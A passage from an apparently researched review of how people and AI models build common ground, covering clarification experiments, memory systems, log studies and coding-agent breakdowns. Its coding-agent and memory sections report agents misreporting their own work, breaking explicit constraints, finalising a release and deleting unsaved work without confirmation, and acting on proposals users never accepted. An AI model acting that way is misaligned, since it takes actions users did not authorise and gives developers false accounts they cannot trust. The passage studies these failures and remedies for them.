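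The person can still catch such a mistake if the model's reply gives them something to check. In the same study, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the helper's point of view and decided whether to accept each placement. GPT-4.1's original replies were often vague, and some just repeated the helper's words.

| What people saw | Accepted wrong placements | Accepted correct placements |
|---|---|---|
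| Original reply | 78% | 79% |
| Reply with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the model reported high uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original reply and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original replies, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped without a downside. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong placements. A real system would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty, and expressions of doubt based on that uncertainty led people to reject more correct placements than wrong ones. The participants were judging recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have corrected the model.

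### Training models to say less

Models may keep their descriptions long because nothing in their training penalises length, whereas people spend time and effort on every word. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua et al., 2025) trained models in simulated reference games that rewarded success and penalised long messages. When the trained models described pictures to people, their messages became up to 41% shorter over the interaction and success rose by 15%. Training on success alone or on length alone didn't produce this result. The model always gave the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would adopt a name that a person proposed.

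Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained the open models Gemma and Llama to refer concisely and consistently to things already mentioned, first using example messages and then preferences between alternatives. In a game like Taboo, where one player describes a word without saying it, the trained models' messages became up to 26% shorter. The trained models also answered questions about documents better than the untrained versions.

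In the joint study with baskets, some pairs settled on short labels such as "dark round basket", which could be too vague when several baskets looked alike. A useful pact has to be short but still let that particular partner identify the right object.

### Remembering what the user accepted

In all these games, partners build common ground within a single session. An agent that works for someone over several months relies on a memory system, which may store the agent's proposal but lose the user's response. Chen and colleagues tested this with 160 scenarios, each placed in a history of 18 sessions. In one scenario, the agent offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either makes this the default or ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The agent should accept the invitation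 if the user made accepting the default, and ask the user if the offer was ignored.

The paired score, called sensitivity, is the share of such pairs in which the agent gets both decisions right. Chen and colleagues tested four models, each with four memory systems, with the full history and with no history. The best score was 0.23. An agent that ignored the user's response and acted with probability *p* in both cases would get both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, so the best result was no higher than an agent could get by tossing a coin. The models were recent but small, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and more capable ones might do better.

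Storing more of a conversation can make an assistant more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. Qwen3.8-Flash with the memory system Mem0 carried out 26% of such proposals. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to its memory, this rate of false common ground rose to 53%. Labeling each proposal with whether the user had accepted it lowered the rate to 29%, still slightly above the original 26%. The labels helped more in a test that supplied the proposals directly instead of through a memory system, where DeepSeek's sensitivity rose from 0.07 to 0.41.

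The information can be lost at several stages. In one scenario, the assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory system LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. Another system, A-Mem, usually stored the user's response but failed to retrieve it, because a brief "yes" shares few words with a later request. The four models' sensitivity was low even when they had the full conversation, ranging from 0.03 to 0.14 in the main comparison. DeepSeek reached only 0.16 in a separate test with reasoning switched on.

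Chen and colleagues found the same problem in the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals that the agents stored, they recorded between 86% and 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Agents also applied agreements to cases the user had excluded. When a user accepted video "for calls with Leah only", three of the four models set up a video call with someone else, even though they had the full history.

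Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, works alongside an existing model and memory system without retraining either. It has three parts:

- A ledger records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted or revised it, where it applies and which part of the dialogue supports this.
- A gate checks the ledger before the agent takes an action with consequences, and blocks the action if the user has not authorised it.
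- A final check searches the original dialogue for proposals or revisions that the ledger missed.

The layer raised sensitivity in all ten combinations of model and memory tested. With the full history, DeepSeek's sensitivity rose from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49. With LangMem, the rate at which Qwen took unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%.

The ledger's contribution is less certain. Chen and colleagues compared the full layer with a version that applied the same rules and consulted the same dialogue but kept no ledger. Using the memory system MemOS, DeepSeek scored 0.44 with the ledger and 0.27 without it. Qwen scored 0.41 and 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the layer's benefit may come from making an agent check before it acts.

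The scenarios are also simpler than ordinary conversation, because the user either clearly accepts a proposal or clearly ignores it. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real chats and found that users explicitly accepted only 7%. In 41% of cases, users carried on with the proposed activity without saying they agreed. If an assistant offers to book in-person sessions from now on and the user replies "Email me the schedule and the address", the user has probably accepted this booking but may not have agreed to a standing rule.

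## Records of real use and what they show about misunderstanding

Logs of real use cover far more people and tasks than any experiment, and they show who asks questions, who makes corrections and who gives up. But misunderstandings are harder to identify in logs than in experiments, where the researchers decide what the user wants and so can tell when an agent gets it wrong. Logs contain only what the user and the agent wrote and did, and a misunderstanding that nobody noticed leaves no correction. Even when there is a correction, it may be unclear whether the agent misunderstood the request, ignored it or made an ordinary mistake.

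### Who asks and who corrects

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of English conversations. WildChat contains chats with OpenAI models by users who got free access in return for sharing their conversations. The Bing Chat set comes from a commercial service that also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, both parties are people, one of whom plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the function of each turn, and its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

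| | People with language models | People with human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that corrected the assistant or restated a request | 23% | 7% |
| User turns that clarified something | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarified something | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant turns that gave more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| Follow-ups by users for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Some users gave up on a conversation and started a new one. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or restating a request from the previous 30 minutes.

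Shaikh and colleagues stress that people clarified three times as often as models, but the people in that comparison were users. Human assistants clarified no more often than the models. The models differed more from human assistants in how much they wrote and how rarely they asked a follow-up question. Part of the follow-up gap comes from the different roles of users and assistants, since a user who asks for a longer story counts as following up. MultiWOZ is also an imperfect comparison because its participants were paid to carry out set tasks, which probably left less unsaid than a request for help with a cover letter.

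Corrective turns tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance of a corrective turn was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 straight after another corrective turn. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 0.08 and 0.32. This fits Clark and Brennan's view that one failure of understanding makes the next more likely. But some requests are harder than others and some users are more demanding, which would produce the same pattern even if no misunderstanding ever caused another.

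### Testing whether models ask when they should

Shaikh and colleagues also used WildChat to build a benchmark called RIFTS. They first trained a forecaster, based on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would next correct the model, clarify something, build on the answer or do none of these. The forecaster was only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so for the benchmark they kept the messages on which it was both correct and most confident.

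The resulting 1,740 messages fall into four groups of roughly equal size. The model under test should ask a clarifying question if the forecaster predicts a correction or a clarification, and a follow-up question if the forecaster predicts that the user will build on the answer. Otherwise, the model should just answer.

Models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, compared with 33% for choosing among the three responses at random. The models were right 96% of the time on messages that called for no question and 2% of the time on the rest. A model that never asked anything would score about 25%, so the low scores mostly reflect answering immediately.

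Shaikh and colleagues then used a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a clarifying question, which raised its score to 54%. The benchmark favours this method, because a forecaster of the same kind had selected the test messages. The expected responses also depend on how people reacted to models from 2023 and 2024. "What causes tailbone pain?" supposedly needs a clarifying question, though many people would be satisfied with a good direct answer.

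Newer models do better on messages from the same logs. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had four later models answer the user messages from 2,000 single-message WildChat exchanges. AI annotators flagged 39.5% of the original replies for going ahead without clarifying the request, compared with 21.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The share flagged for making unstated assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10%. But the share flagged for giving too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%, so the newer model may sometimes cover several interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant.

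### Misunderstandings that nobody mentions

In their main analysis, Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It identified failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One common failure was the "silent mismatch", in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's but its answer is plausible enough that neither party objects.

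Sometimes the user holds the mistaken assumption. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked models questions that assumed false claims about German politics. One question was whether voters resented the AfD party's opposition to permanent border controls within the EU. The party actually supports such controls, but Llama 3 replied that many voters were angry about its opposition. A real user who held the false belief would have had no reason to correct that answer, so a search of the logs for complaints would miss it.

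Most of the conversations behind the 79% figure contained only one user message, so the user had no later turn to complain in. Among longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. Some users who left without comment may also have been satisfied, and the annotator had to infer what they wanted. Still, counting complaints clearly misses many failures.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the result and see whether it works. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing. Logs of programming work should therefore record misunderstandings more fully than logs of most other work.

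### What developers correct in coding agents

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used the agents in code editors or from the command line. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer's later message corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Each episode had to be supported by quotations from the session. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

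Tang and colleagues did not separate failures of common ground from other failures, but their descriptions allow a rough division. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to more than one category.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Mostly ignored instructions |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Common ground |
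| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Error that misleads the developer |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Plain error |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Plain error |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Partly common ground |
| Ran malformed commands or tools | 2.9% | Plain error |

The clearest failures of common ground are misread requests. For example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. In 44% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 attributed the misreading to a gap in the developer's instructions. Agents that go beyond a request sometimes make a similar mistake, such as treating a question about the code as permission to change it. The two categories overlap and together cover about a third of all episodes.

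Counting episodes by cause gives a lower estimate. GPT-5.4 attributed 15.4% of episodes to vague instructions and 4.3% to lost context, about a fifth altogether. It could not determine a cause in 27% of episodes, and its attributions matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

Broken constraints are different because the developer had already said what they wanted. Some agents marked tasks as done without waiting for approval, even after developers had repeatedly told them to wait. A clarifying question would not have helped. Some of these cases may still involve lost common ground, as when the flight software deleted the pilots' altitude limits. The log records the developer's instruction, but it may not record whether the software was still passing that instruction to the model when the agent broke it.

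False reports can damage common ground that was sound before. If an agent wrongly reports that a test passed, the developer will plan the next request as if it had passed.

Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one case an agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and in another an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. Among episodes where the log showed the problem being resolved, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91% and without prompting in 3%. This comparison is a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the data include only episodes in which a developer objected.

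The number of breakdowns per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which had fewer breakdowns per message. Broken constraints made up a growing share of the remaining breakdowns, while the share involving misread requests showed no clear trend in either setting.

The number of breakdowns researchers find depends heavily on how they define one. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat that found developers pushed back in 41% of turns. They took most of their command-line sessions from SWE-chat, but their stricter method found only about five breakdowns per 100 developer turns across all their command-line sessions.

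### An agent that stops to ask

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, accounts for more of Tang and colleagues' sessions than any other agent they could identify. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on about 500,000 sessions, presents a more favourable view of Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

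Claude Code stopped most often to offer users a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. When users interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections.

These findings are consistent with the chat logs. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve models that mostly wrote text. Claude Code changes files and runs commands, and Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. The measures also differ. Shaikh and colleagues counted clarifications as a share of turns, whereas Anthropic compared the agent's questions with users' interruptions. Correcting the agent after it finishes is not an interruption, so Claude Code could ask more often than users interrupt while users still do most of the correcting.

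Anthropic was also studying its own product, using sessions that outsiders can't inspect and classifications made by Claude. The company acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often the agent asks. Its figures are good evidence that a widely used agent now asks questions regularly, but they don't measure how many misunderstandings those questions prevent.

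### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose a question takes the user 30 seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix. The agent should then ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would destroy eight hours of work, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. This is one way to quantify Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion.

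The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate *p*. In the puzzle experiments by Poelitz and colleagues, models often picked the wrong piece without reporting any more doubt. The delay caused by a question also varies. A user watching the screen can answer in seconds, but an agent that stops overnight to wait for an answer may lose hours of work. Some developers in Tang and colleagues' data had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, but the agents kept asking. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The company opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action.

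Some models ask clarifying questions far more often than others. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than the programming tasks required, and that extra reasoning didn't make them ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

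According to *CONTRA* (2026), models left to decide for themselves when to ask clarifying questions often fail to ask necessary ones. ClarifyGPT instead writes several versions of a program and asks about points on which they behave differently, but this produces many unnecessary questions.

Asking good questions can help agents considerably when a request leaves out essential details. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Agents received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before they started building. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of tasks without any contact with the client, 49% when it asked questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions.

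Asking probably helps less in everyday use than it did in this experiment. The tests depended on details such as the exact format of inputs and outputs, which an agent could rarely guess. The instructions also told agents to ask about such details, and the simulated client always answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would ask unprompted or whether a busy client would reply.

Even after the simulated client fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, agents described it incorrectly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model.
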